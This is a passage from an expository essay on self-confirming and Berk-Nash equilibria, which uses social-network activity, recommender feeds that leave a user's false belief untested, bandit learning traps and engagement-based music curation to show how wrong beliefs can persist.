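Dekel and colleagues add a different requirement, that players use what they know about each other's payoffs. A newcomer who knows that a price war would cost the established firm 1, and that giving way would cost it nothing, can work out that the firm will give way. The newcomer then enters, even without any experience of entry. In the three-player game, the two who hold back can no longer disagree about what the third player would do if that player's payoffs clearly favour one choice. Dekel and colleagues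 call the result a rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium.

They do not require a player to predict an opponent's later moves from his payoffs once he has done something unexpected, because she may reasonably suspect that she misjudged those payoffs. The refinement also doesn't help a player who doesn't know what the others want. If the newcomer had no idea of the established firm's costs, fear of a price war would be as reasonable as before.

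Knowing what other people can see may also help. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, imagine a player who can join a game or stay out. Two others play matching pennies, in which the first wins if their coins match and the second wins if they differ. If she joins, she receives the first player's payoff (1 or −1) plus 0.1. If she stays out, she gets 0 and sees nothing.

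Suppose the other two play every round whether she joins or not, and she knows that they see each other's choices. She can infer that they have learned to show heads and tails equally often, because one of them could exploit any other pattern. Joining is therefore worth 0.1 on average, and she should join. But if the other two can play only when she joins, they have had no practice. She may then fear that the first player would lose, in which case she would lose 0.9, so she stays out. Her own feedback is the same in both cases, but only in the first does she know that the others have had a chance to learn.

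### The inactivity trap

Battigalli and colleagues apply these ideas to people on a social network, using Twitter as their illustration. Each user chooses a level of activity *a*, such as how much to post, which can't be below zero. Her payoff is:

*u* = *αa* − *a*²/2 + *ax*

*α* is the pleasure she takes in posting for its own sake, and *a*²/2 is the burden of posting, which rises faster the more she posts. The effect of other people on her is *x*, a weighted sum of their activity. A person's weight is positive if his response makes posting more rewarding for her and negative if it makes posting worse. She knows the formula and her own *α*, but she doesn't know *x* and may not realise that it comes from a network of people. After posting, she observes only her payoff, for example through likes and what people tell her in person.

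A small increase in activity changes her payoff by *α* − *a* + *x* per unit. Her best choice is therefore *a* = *α* + *x*, or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose *α* is 1 and the true *x* is 0.5. The table shows what happens to users with different beliefs about *x*.

| Belief about *x* | Activity chosen | Payoff expected | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (true) | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
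| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimist in the first row gets less than she expected and posts less, while the mild pessimist in the third row gets more than she expected and posts more. Both can calculate the true *x* from their payoffs, because *x* = *u*/*a* − *α* + *a*/2. For the mild pessimist this is 0.625/0.5 − 1 + 0.25, or 0.5.

The user in the last row believes that other people's responses would cancel out all her pleasure in posting, so she posts nothing. She expects a payoff of 0 and gets it, but she would have got 0 whatever the value of *x*, because the formula multiplies *x* by her activity. She therefore learns nothing about *x*, keeps her belief and stays inactive, although the best choice would have given her a payoff of 1.125. Battigalli and colleagues call this an inactivity trap. It affects only users who believe that *x* is −1 or lower, since anyone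 less pessimistic posts at least a little and learns the true value of *x*.

One user's silence also affects the people who would have benefited from her posts. In one example with four users, *α* is 0.1 and every link carries a positive effect of 0.2. In the only Nash equilibrium, all four are active. There are 2⁴ = 16 self-confirming equilibria, because any subset of the four can be inactive. If the fourth user is silent, the first user's best activity falls from 0.129 to 0.1. The active users are right about *x*, but their *x* is lower than it would be if the inactive users had not made a mistake.

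Users can become stuck even if they all start out active. Battigalli and colleagues simulated four users with a mixture of positive and negative effects, each of whom expected *x* to stay as it was in the previous round. All four reached the Nash equilibrium from one set of initial beliefs. From another set, one user stopped posting after two rounds and never returned, and the other three settled into stable behavior without her. Under this learning rule, the number of inactive users can rise but never fall.

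Inactivity is the simplest way for a user to stay wrong, but an active user can also be wrong indefinitely. In a second version of the model, every user gets an extra benefit *y* from the platform's overall popularity, whether or not she posts. Her payoff is now a single number that depends on two unknowns, *x* and *y*. If *α* is still 1, *x* is still 0.5 and *y* is 1, a user who believes that *x* is 1 and *y* is 0 chooses an activity of 2. She expects 2 − 2 + 2 + 0 = 2, and she gets 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 2. She attributes to her followers a benefit that comes from the platform as a whole. She would get 2.125 if she cut her activity to 1.5, but she has no reason to try because her payoff already matches what she expected.

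Such errors can reinforce each other. In a simulation of three users connected in a line, each believed that all three were directly connected. Their activity settled at around 1.6 each, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 in the Nash equilibrium. When one user posted more, the platform became livelier for the others, who attributed this to their own followers and posted more themselves. A false belief can therefore last even when a user gets plenty of feedback, if the feedback combines the effects of two causes that she needs to tell apart.

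The distinction between the two equilibria matters for anyone who wants to change people's behaviour. In Todesco's article for Bocconi University, *Selfconfirming Equilibrium*, Battigalli explains that people in a harmful Nash equilibrium already know they are making their best choice, so a planner has to change their incentives. People in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not Nash don't realise they could do better, so information may work better than incentives.

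### Resting points and how people reach them

People in a self-confirming equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but the definition doesn't specify how they got there or how often people in their position do. The chance of getting stuck depends on what users believed at the start and on how they learn. So if four users have sixteen self-confirming equilibria, only one of which is Nash, it doesn't follow that their chance of being stuck is 15 in 16.

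Learning may not settle at all. Fudenberg and Levine's general result is that if play converges, it should converge at least to a self-confirming equilibrium. When they wrote, it was still an open question in general whether play converges. In the four-user network with only positive effects, beliefs settle when each effect is 0.9, but when each effect is 1.0, two users who influence each other push their beliefs back and forth without settling.

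The link between learning and self-confirming equilibrium also depends on three assumptions about the players. They must give up beliefs that a lot of evidence contradicts. They must eventually stop experimenting, because people who keep trying other actions may discover their mistakes. And they must not choose actions to influence what others do later. The music listeners who skipped songs they liked in order to steer their recommendations violated the last assumption.

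Some self-confirming equilibria are also much easier to disturb than others. Hahn suggested that firms might keep their prices fixed because they wrongly expected any change to reduce profits. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that such a mistake would last. Firms make small price changes all the time, and inflation alters their real prices even when they do nothing, so they would gradually learn which direction raises profits. The inactivity trap seems fragile for the same reason, since a user who posts once on a whim can calculate *x*.

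But a little evidence can also support a mistaken belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that attract foreign investors by granting them monopolies. One unit of investment creates a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition, but the investor's share is 2 under a monopoly and 1 under competition. Now and then one country refuses to grant monopolies, and the investor moves everything to the other. An international agency that studies the record will find that refusal brings a benefit of 0 and advise both countries to keep granting monopolies. If both had refused at once, the investor would have had nowhere better to go, and each country would have had a benefit of 4. The agency's data are accurate, but they include no case in which both countries refused at the same time.

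### Players who doubt their own models

So far each player has trusted her conjecture as long as it fitted her feedback. Formenti's thesis extends self-confirming equilibrium to players who treat every conjecture as an approximation and worry that all the ones they have thought of may be wrong. This doubt distinguishes them from people who unknowingly learn within a misspecified model, meaning one that can't represent the true process whatever values its parameters take.

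A doubtful player starts from a conjecture *q* and considers alternatives *p* to it. She adds a penalty *c*(*p*, *q*) that grows as *p* becomes less plausible in the light of *q*, and values an action *a* at the lowest total she can find:

min over *p* of [*U*(*a*, *p*) + *c*(*p*, *q*)]

*U*(*a*, *p*) is the action's expected payoff if *p* is true. When the penalty for distant alternatives is small, the player seriously doubts *q*. If the penalty is infinite for every alternative, she trusts *q*, as an ordinary player does. If she holds several conjectures, she values the action under each one and then combines the results. In what Formenti calls a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, each action is best by this standard and every conjecture fits the feedback.

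This means that some Nash equilibria are not self-confirming. Suppose many people play each role in the Ann and Bob example. If two thirds of the Bobs play safe, an Ann who takes the risk gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as she gets by playing safe. If half the Anns take the risk, the Bobs are also indifferent between their two actions. When both are true, this is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which here means people in the same role divide between two actions in fixed proportions.

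Now suppose the Anns doubt the figure of two thirds, with a penalty of, say, 9(*p* − 2/3)², where *p* is the share of Bobs who play safe. The risky action is then worth 1.75 to them, the lowest value of 3*p* + 9(*p* − 2/3)², which occurs at *p* = 1/2. Playing safe is still worth 2, because it pays 2 whatever the Bobs do. An Ann who has taken the risk many times knows from her payoffs that two thirds is the right figure, but she still prefers to play safe. The Anns therefore don't stay divided between the two actions, and the Nash equilibrium is not self-confirming for players like these. Formenti defines a stricter "robust" Nash equilibrium, in which each action remains best even for players with such doubts, and proves that every such equilibrium is self-confirming in the new sense.

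Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of not knowing which of several conjectures is true, can make people stick to what they know, because they have a record of how familiar actions turn out and are cautious about untried ones. Battigalli and others showed that if players observe their own payoffs, more aversion of this kind can add self-confirming equilibria but never remove any. Formenti shows by counterexample that this result does not hold in general once players also doubt that any of their conjectures is true. It still holds if they observe their payoffs and their doubts concern only what their feedback leaves open. More informative feedback never adds an equilibrium and may remove some, even for players who doubt their models.

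## How a user's false belief can go uncontradicted

A user can read every item in her feed and still hold a false belief about the items it leaves out. The following example uses invented numbers.

### Source A and source B

In each round, the system shows the user one item from source A or source B. She sees which source it comes from, then reads it or skips it. Reading takes time and effort, which she values at 0.5. A useful item is worth 1 to her and a useless one is worth nothing. Items from A are useful 60% of the time, so reading one brings her 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average. Items from B are useful 70% of the time, so reading one brings her 0.2 on average. She is right about A but believes that items from B are useful only 40% of the time.

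| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of useful items | 60% | 70% |
| Share she believes is useful | 60% | 40% |
| Average gain from reading | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gain she expects from reading | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| What she does with an item | Reads it | Skips it |

The 40% is only her best estimate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work like running counts of good and bad results, and its average is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. Her belief about B is Beta(2, 3), which has an average of 2/5, or 40%. She would have this belief if she had started by thinking every rate equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), and then read one useful item from B and two useless ones.

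Her belief implies a 31% chance that B is worth reading and an 18% chance that it is better than A. Just three useful items in a row from B could change her mind, because they would raise her estimate to 5/8, above her figure for A. She could have formed this belief without being careless. If people each try three items from a source that is useful 70% of the time, about 22% of them will find at most one useful item.

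The system maximises clicks. It predicts that she will open every item from A and none from B, so it shows her only A.

### Checking the two conditions

The user meets both conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium. Her action is best given her conjecture, because she expects to gain 0.1 by reading A and to lose 0.1 by reading B. Her conjecture also fits what she observes, because she expects 60% of the items from A to be useful, and 60% are. No items from B arrive, so her feedback would be the same whatever she believed about B.

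The system also meets both conditions. It predicts one click a round from A and none from B, so showing A is its best choice, and she clicks as predicted. Its conjecture about B is also untested, but it is true because she would skip B. The system therefore predicts her behaviour correctly even though her belief about the world is false.

A user who knew the true rates could produce the same feed if she planned to skip B anyway. That would be an odd Nash equilibrium, like the one in which an established firm plans a price war that would hurt itself. If the user can also search for B, the stuck state is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because someone who knew the true rates would switch to B and gain 0.1 a round.

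Over 1,000 rounds, she gains about 100 from A and could have gained 200 from B. The company records 1,000 clicks on 1,000 items. It would record the same if she knew the truth and read items from B instead, so it cannot detect her loss with any measure based on clicks. If the company asked her after each item whether it was useful, it would learn that A is useful 60% of the time, but it would learn nothing about B.

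Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that recommender systems frustrate users' second-order desires, meaning their desires about what to want, because the systems rely on uninformative behavioural signals. He recommends systems that users can control and that explain their choices. Such controls would help the party guest who keeps eating crisps against his better judgement, but not this user, who on reflection still thinks B is a waste of time and would probably use the controls to block it.

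Removing the system wouldn't necessarily correct her belief either, because in a feed that alternated between the two sources, she would skip every item from B. But suppose she opens one item from B in twenty, by mistake or out of boredom. In 1,000 rounds of the alternating feed, she would read about 25 items from B and find 17 or 18 of them useful, which would raise her estimate to about 65%. The filtered feed prevents this because it shows her no items from B.

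### People who get stuck on their own

Economists studied a one-person version of this problem long before feeds existed. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler playing a slot machine whose two arms pay out at unknown rates. Each price brings in money and provides information about demand. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand.

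A seller may stop learning about demand at a price because experiments reduce profit. After an unlucky run at one price, the seller's estimate of demand there may fall so low that another trial no longer seems worth the lost profit. The seller then stops trying that price and gets no more evidence about it. This result depends on discounting, which means valuing money now above money later. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete under the corresponding rule without discounting.

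Rothschild's seller pays for each experiment and also benefits from what it reveals, so he may decide that more information isn't worth the price. In the feed, the system chooses the items, but the user is the one who would benefit from learning about B. A system that maximises clicks gives no weight to that benefit, so nobody decides whether the information is worth getting.

Harrison and colleagues examine a short-sighted seller, who always picks the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. In one example, the seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so sales at that price can't distinguish them. A seller who thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being right will charge 1, sell to half the customers as expected, and never learn which formula is right. Yet the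 best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller is charging the wrong price either way. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call such situations learning traps. They prove that even someone who values experimentation can fall into one, with actions that become less and less informative over time.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out when a learner who never explores can get stuck permanently. The answer depends on whether there is what the paper calls a decoy, a false account of the world that makes the wrong option look best but is correct about how well that option performs. In the example, a world in which B is useful 40% of the time is a decoy, because it makes A look best and is correct about A. Slivkins and colleagues prove that when the learner is choosing among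 finitely many possible accounts, a decoy creates some chance of getting stuck for ever. Without a decoy, the learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A decoy disappears if one option reveals enough about the other. If the user knew that the two sources' rates added up to 130%, she could work out from her experience of A that B was useful 70% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues note that this chance could be very small.

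### Users who narrow their own choices

Items in a large catalogue are often similar, so a user who tries one learns something about others like it. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated users who choose based on what they learn this way, to explain a finding by Nguyen and others (2014). Film viewers who didn't follow recommendations also chose increasingly similar films, and recommendations could make viewers' choices more varied.

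In the simulation, each user picks 20 items from a catalogue of 200 arranged in a ring, with similar items close together. The value of item *n* to user *i* is:

*x*ᵢₙ = *v*ᵢₙ + *βv*ₙ

Here *v*ₙ is the part of the value that all users share, *v*ᵢₙ is the user's own taste, and *β* sets how much the shared part matters. The user learns an item's value only by trying it. The values of two items *d* steps apart have a correlation of *ρ*ᵈ, so when *ρ* is higher, she learns more about an item's neighbours by trying it. She always picks the untried item with the highest *μ* − *γs*²/2, where *μ* is the value she expects, *s*² is the variance, which measures her uncertainty about that value, and *γ* is her dislike of risk.

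Aridor and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of four items, where *ρ* is 0.5 and each item has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. A user tries item 0 and finds it is worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each of its neighbours and 0.125 from the item on the far side, so she picks a neighbour.

If item 0 turns out to be worth −0.5, she expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from the far item. A user who doesn't mind risk picks the far item. But trying item 0 has reduced her uncertainty about the neighbours to 0.75, compared with about 0.94 for the far item. If her risk aversion *γ* is above 4/3, she picks a neighbour even though she expects to like it less. A cautious user may therefore stay close to something she disliked because she is less uncertain about the items near it.

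In the full simulation, users without recommendations moved shorter and shorter distances from one choice to the next whenever *ρ* was above zero. Recommendations partly offset this narrowing and increased the value users got from their choices, but they also made different users' choices more alike. Among users who had no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with less varied choices tended to do better, because people stay near something good and move away when they are disappointed.

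So the recommender does not cause all narrowing. But the recommender in this simulation has data on the shared part of every item's value and on each user's initial beliefs, and it gives users accurate information, whereas the system in the A and B example only predicts clicks. If that system reported that B was useful 70% of the time and the user believed it, she would start reading B.

A field experiment offers some evidence that recommendations can inform people in this way. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, for six months. They divided the 750 films that the site rated highest for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. Films in the second appeared only in surveys that asked users how good they expected the films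 to be. Films in the third, the control group, appeared in neither recommendations nor surveys.

Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Including a film in a survey raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the rate by 1.8, so recommendations did more than bring films to users' attention. When users had been very uncertain about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to look up the film's details. Users who already felt sure had less room to change their minds. These beliefs were about how much users would enjoy a film, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations correct factual errors.

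### The argument in five premises

The A and B example is one case of a more general argument with five premises:

1. The user's responses determine what the system shows her.
2. The system predicts that items contradicting her belief will get less engagement than others.
3. She has no other source of information on the matter.
4. She draws no conclusion from what is missing from her feed.
5. The system explores too little to correct her.

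If all five premises are true, the feed leaves out the items that could correct her, she doesn't hear about them elsewhere, and she doesn't work out what she would have learned from them. She then has a stuck belief, meaning a false belief that her data will never contradict while she and the system keep acting as they do. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

A user's responses only partly determine what she sees. She chooses accounts to follow, friends send her links, and some news reaches nearly everyone. Predictions about individual users are also weak, so skipping a single item may change little. But her false belief can still go uncontradicted if the system shows her fewer items that contradict it because it predicts a weak response to them. The system may base that prediction on other people's behaviour. If users with similar histories skip these items, it may leave them out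 of her feed before she has skipped any herself.

Items that contradict a user may get more engagement if they make her angry, and a system that gives a high weight to replies may then show her more of them. For many political disputes, this objection defeats the argument that a false belief will go uncontradicted. The objection is weaker when a belief makes contrary items seem dull. The user in the example thinks B isn't worth her time, so she has no reason to argue with it. Even when the system shows a user contrary posts because they anger her, the posts most likely to make her reply may not contain the best evidence.

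Most people also get information from outside the platform. Suppose a friend has read ten items from B, found seven useful, and tells the user so. If she trusts the friend's judgement as much as her own, her belief becomes Beta(9, 6), with an average of 60%, and B now seems worth reading. Using the feed alone, she might have kept her false belief for years. This is the most damaging objection to the claim that beliefs become stuck, because the correction needs no change to the system.

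The objection is stronger for some beliefs than for others. A user with a false belief about vaccines will probably meet a nurse or a vaccinated relative eventually. But a user who wrongly considers source B useless has no reason to ask about it, and few people will ever mention it to her. Her friends may also have similar feeds and gaps in what they know. The premise is therefore most plausible for narrow subjects that rarely come up in conversation and have little effect on daily life.

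The platform may not detect when outside information changes her mind. Aridor and colleagues point out that a system that sees only users' choices on the platform can miss information contained in their beliefs. After talking to her friend, the user would read B, but the system still predicts that she would skip it and doesn't show it to her. Her belief is now closer to the truth, but the system's prediction is wrong and can stay wrong for the same reason her belief did. If she searches for B, her clicks will correct the prediction.

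A user who notices that she never sees B can't infer anything about its quality if the system shows only what she is likely to click on. B would be missing whether it was useful 40% or 70% of the time.

She could also draw the wrong conclusion from B's absence. Suppose she thinks that the system looks for useful items, and that she would have had a 90% chance of seeing B by now if it were better than A, and no chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, not seeing B then lowers her estimate of the chance that it is better from 18% to about 2%. The MovieLens results make this mistake plausible, since users there treated a recommendation as information about quality. The premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs, which is only that B's absence doesn't move her towards the truth.

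Many platforms use exploration, which means showing users some items that the system predicts they will skip. Suppose the system gives 1% of its slots to B, so that ten items from B appear in 1,000 rounds, and the user skips all ten. Her skips confirm the system's prediction, but she has learned nothing because she hasn't read anything from B. If she opens one in twenty items from B by accident, she will read one about every 2,000 rounds. Exploration works faster when she can learn something without clicking, for example from a headline that reports the result of a vaccine trial.

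A small amount of evidence can also leave most people too pessimistic. Psychologists call it the hot stove effect when people avoid something after a bad experience and so never correct a mistaken impression of it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a weaker form of the effect remains when people try the thing less often instead of avoiding it.

In his example, an option has an average payoff of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, and once more otherwise. The learner's final average has a mean of −0.14 and is below zero in 59% of cases. This happens because ten more results dilute a lucky start much more than one more result dilutes an unlucky start. Learners who use Bayes' rule are right on average across all the options they might face, but most of them end up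 with estimates that are too low. The bias disappears as results accumulate, so a steady supply of items from B would eventually correct the user if she read them.

Even if each user explores a little and they share what they find, they may never discover the truth about B. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that many kinds of short-sighted behaviour can lead a whole series of users to neglect the better option, even when they can all see earlier results. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, gave each user several choices in a row, which gave users a reason to experiment early and use what they learned later. Their model is close to the A and B example, with Beta beliefs, a small cost for each choice and the option to skip. Users still had a positive probability of giving up on the better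 option after a limited number of tries.

Changes in users' circumstances may work better. Slivkins and colleagues find that a learner that never explores can succeed in some settings if it faces varied enough situations. On a long train journey, for instance, the user might give up only 0.3 by reading. She would then expect to gain 0.1 from an item from B, so she would read it if it appeared. A system with this information would predict a click on an item from either source, so its predictions would not favour A. If it happened to show B often enough on such journeys, she could learn that B was good without a planned experiment.

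### A true belief with the same protection

Now suppose B really is useful only 40% of the time. The feed, the clicks and the user's belief are the same as before, but she loses nothing. A researcher cannot distinguish this case from the original one using any record of her behaviour on the platform, so finding that a user never sees anything against her belief is not evidence that the belief is false.

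This protection may even be harmless for most users. If Beta(2, 3) describes the range of sources that make a poor first impression like B's, 82% of those sources are no better than A, so a user who ignores them all usually makes the right choice. But she can't tell from her feed which ones are exceptions, and even when she is right about a source, she would have believed the same thing if she had been wrong.

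### A user who distrusts what she sees

Some users see many items that contradict their beliefs but dismiss them, as in the echo chambers that Nguyen distinguishes from bubbles. Suppose the system shows the user B as often as A, and she reads all of it. 70% of B's items are useful, but she has heard that B plants convincing falsehoods, so she dismisses three in seven of the useful ones as tricks. She therefore counts 0.7 × 4/7 = 40% of B's items as useful, which is the share she expected.

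After 100 items, her belief is Beta(42, 63). The average is still 40%, but the standard deviation, which measures her uncertainty, has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.05, so more exposure has made her more certain of a false belief. Her belief is stuck in the sense that her data, as she interprets them, never contradict it. But the five premises don't explain why it is stuck, since the system has hidden nothing from her. More items from B would make her even more certain unless something first changed her view of the source.

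### A user who knows that her feed is filtered

If the user knows that the system selects items by predicted clicks, she knows that her low opinion of B has never had a fair test. This gives her a reason to look for evidence, but it isn't evidence that B is good.

A user may also hide information. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) extends Rothschild's problem to a customer who knows that the seller is learning from each purchase. A customer who values the product highly may refuse a high price so that the next offer will be lower. The seller's best choice is often a price that reveals nothing about the customer, so the seller stops learning even though both sides understand the situation. A user who ignores things she likes in order to control her feed makes it similarly hard for a recommender to learn her tastes. The parallel is limited because the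 buyer gains at the seller's expense, while both the user and the platform may benefit from better recommendations.

The user could instead make the system show her B. In Shirali's model, users commit to a way of responding, and the algorithm then chooses what is best for it given that behaviour. She would have to commit to reading every item from B and also to skipping items from A, which she likes, until the system showed her something else. Reading B alone wouldn't be enough, because the system already gets a click each round from A and would gain nothing by switching. By her own estimate, each item from B she read would leave her 0.2 worse off than an item from A, so she will do this only if she doubts that estimate and cares enough about her future reading.

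## How a platform's predictions can confirm themselves

In the example of sources A and B, the user held a false belief and the system predicted her behaviour correctly. The reverse can also happen, as when a listener knows that her recommendations bore her but the platform's data keep supporting a mistaken account of what she would enjoy.

*Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, a 2026 paper by Samsun Knight in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, calls it a self-confirming equilibrium when a platform's predictions are accurate only as long as it keeps making the same recommendations.

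### Familiarity and quality

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled taste as something people build up through experience. In their model, more familiarity always means more enjoyment. Knight objects, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, a short account of his paper, that people get sick of songs they once loved. In his model, enjoyment of a style rises over the first encounters, peaks and then falls. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) also models musical taste as changing with each encounter, to explain why some countries' music markets stay diverse and others become formulaic.

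This makes engagement hard to interpret. A listener may respond strongly because a song is excellent, or because she has heard just enough of the style to enjoy it. She may respond weakly because the song is bad, because the style is new to her, or because she has heard too much of it.

In Knight's model, a curator, either an algorithm or a person, chooses what people hear. One version of the curator accounts for the effect of familiarity but doesn't look far ahead. In an invented example, a listener gives every song in her usual style 5 out of 10. She gives a new style 2 for each of the first five songs and 8 for each song after that. After ten songs, both styles total 50. A curator that ends its trial before the tenth song will drop the new style, and one that continues past it will keep the style. Knight argues that platforms' trials last weeks or months, while people can take years to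 learn to like a genre.

As an example, he suggests that if a platform had tested early hip-hop in 1978 on people used to disco and funk, they would have responded weakly and the platform would have stopped promoting it. But human curators made much the same mistake, since by his own account radio stations avoided hip-hop for years. It grew anyway because people could hear it at parties and buy the records.

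A short-sighted curator of this kind has no false belief, so its failure is not a self-confirming equilibrium. Knight's other curator falsely assumes that every style has a fixed quality and that engagement measures it. It overlooks that its own past recommendations made some styles familiar and left others strange. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight proved that this curator's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. When people respond weakly to an unfamiliar style, the curator concludes that the style is bad, and since it thinks quality never changes, it sees no reason to try again.

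### Alternating between two poor choices

The same curator can end up switching between two items that both disappoint, which Knight calls straddling. Suppose a platform plays a listener two bands, one good and one dull. Her enjoyment of each band, again given an invented score out of 10, depends on its share of her recent listening.

| Share of recent plays | Score for the good band | Score for the dull band |
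|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 |

If the platform gives the good band 90% of plays and the dull band 10%, both score 4. A platform that treats each band's quality as fixed therefore estimates that the bands are equally good and that any mix would score 4. If it plays the good band slightly less, the listener enjoys that band more, so the platform plays it more again. If it plays the good band slightly more, she enjoys it less, so the platform plays the dull band more. The mix therefore stays near 90% to 10%.

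At that mix, the curator predicts a score of 4 and gets 4, although an even split would give the listener an average of (9 + 5)/2 = 7. The predictions are accurate because they concern only the mix that the platform plays. Playing both bands doesn't count as exploration, since the curator thinks they are tied for best.

Knight's model concerns taste, so it doesn't show that a platform can keep people wrong about facts. The listener in this example knows that she is tired of the good band, and she can search for something else or cancel her subscription. A person with a false belief about vaccines has no similar sign that something is wrong.

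### Why a less accurate system can be better

Knight finds that moderate prediction error can make listeners better off in the long run. In the example, if an error leads the platform to underrate the good band for a while and split the plays evenly, the listener gets a rest from the good band and becomes a little more used to the dull one, and her average score rises from 4 to 7. According to Dolan, in versions of the model with three or more items, errors can also expose people to an unfamiliar item enough that they start liking it.

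As error increases, the listener's welfare first rises, then falls because the platform recommends many things she would never like. The curator also doesn't necessarily learn from errors. After the even split, the good band scores 9, which is higher than the curator had estimated, so the curator starts overplaying it again. Errors help only while they keep changing what people hear, and a platform could get the same benefit by adding variety on purpose.

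These results all come from mathematical proofs and simulations, with 1,000 runs to check the proofs. Knight studied no actual listeners. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that Knight's paper doesn't show that Netflix or Spotify is making its service stale. The paper does predict that systems built for short-term engagement will narrow people's recommendations and bore them faster than human editors would, which researchers could test.

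In a field experiment on the Chinese app WeChat, *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) found that users were more likely to click on articles that repeated what they had already seen, which helps to explain why a system trained on clicks would favour familiar material. But users were more likely to engage with novel articles when an algorithm selected the articles than when the app showed social cues from other people. This counts against the idea that algorithms are always worse than people at introducing new things. The experiment did not directly test Knight's prediction, which concerns professional editors and boredom that builds up over years.

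### Models that cannot be right

The curator's mistake is about what kind of thing quality is, and no estimate of a fixed quality can correct it, so its model is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for players who learn with such models. It has two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is best given her belief.
2. Her belief gives weight only to the models that fit her data best, out of those she considers possible.

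They measure fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one player with no private information, it is:

*K*(*θ*) = Σ *σ*(*x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*) ln[*Q*(*y* | *x*) / *M*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)]

Here *σ*(*x*) is how often the player takes action *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the true probability that *y* follows, and *M*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) is the probability according to the model with parameters *θ*. The sum covers every combination of *x* and *y*. The best-fitting model has the smallest *K*. Because *σ* appears in the formula, the model that fits best depends on what she does.

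One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches him perform again. The two scores are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her comments have no effect. She doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and assumes that the second score equals the first plus some effect of what she said.

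If she praised everyone above average and criticised everyone below it, the praised students would drop by 0.8 on average and the criticised ones would improve by 0.8, so she would conclude that criticism works. She dislikes being insincere, which makes her reluctant to criticise a good performance. If her reluctance equals 1.81 times the student's score, she ends up criticising everyone who scores below 1, which is 84% of students. Those students then improve by 0.29 on average, and the few she praises drop by 1.53. The gap of about 1.81 between the two groups is just enough to make criticising a student with a score of 1 seem worthwhile.

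The instructor's records contradict her model. It predicts that students who score 0.5 and are criticized will average 0.79 next time, but they actually average 0. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's conjecture must agree with everything she observes. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, it need only fit better than the alternatives she considers, even if it fits badly. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the true model is among those she considers, but her data can't distinguish it from some of the others, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If her data do distinguish it from all the others, the Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

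The curator with the two bands could be in either situation. If the mix stays at exactly 90% to 10%, the belief that both bands deserve a 4 fits all the data, so the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the mix keeps drifting around 90%, the data show that the good band does better after a rest, but a model that assumes each band's quality is fixed can only explain the difference as noise. Esponda and Pouzo note that macroeconomists sometimes use "self-confirming equilibrium" broadly enough to cover players with misspecified models.

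These problems need different remedies. A seller who has never tried a price can learn from trying it. The instructor already has plenty of data on both praise and criticism, and more of it would not correct her mistake. More data would not help the curator either, who needs a model that includes familiarity.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank charges him a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and so makes default more likely.

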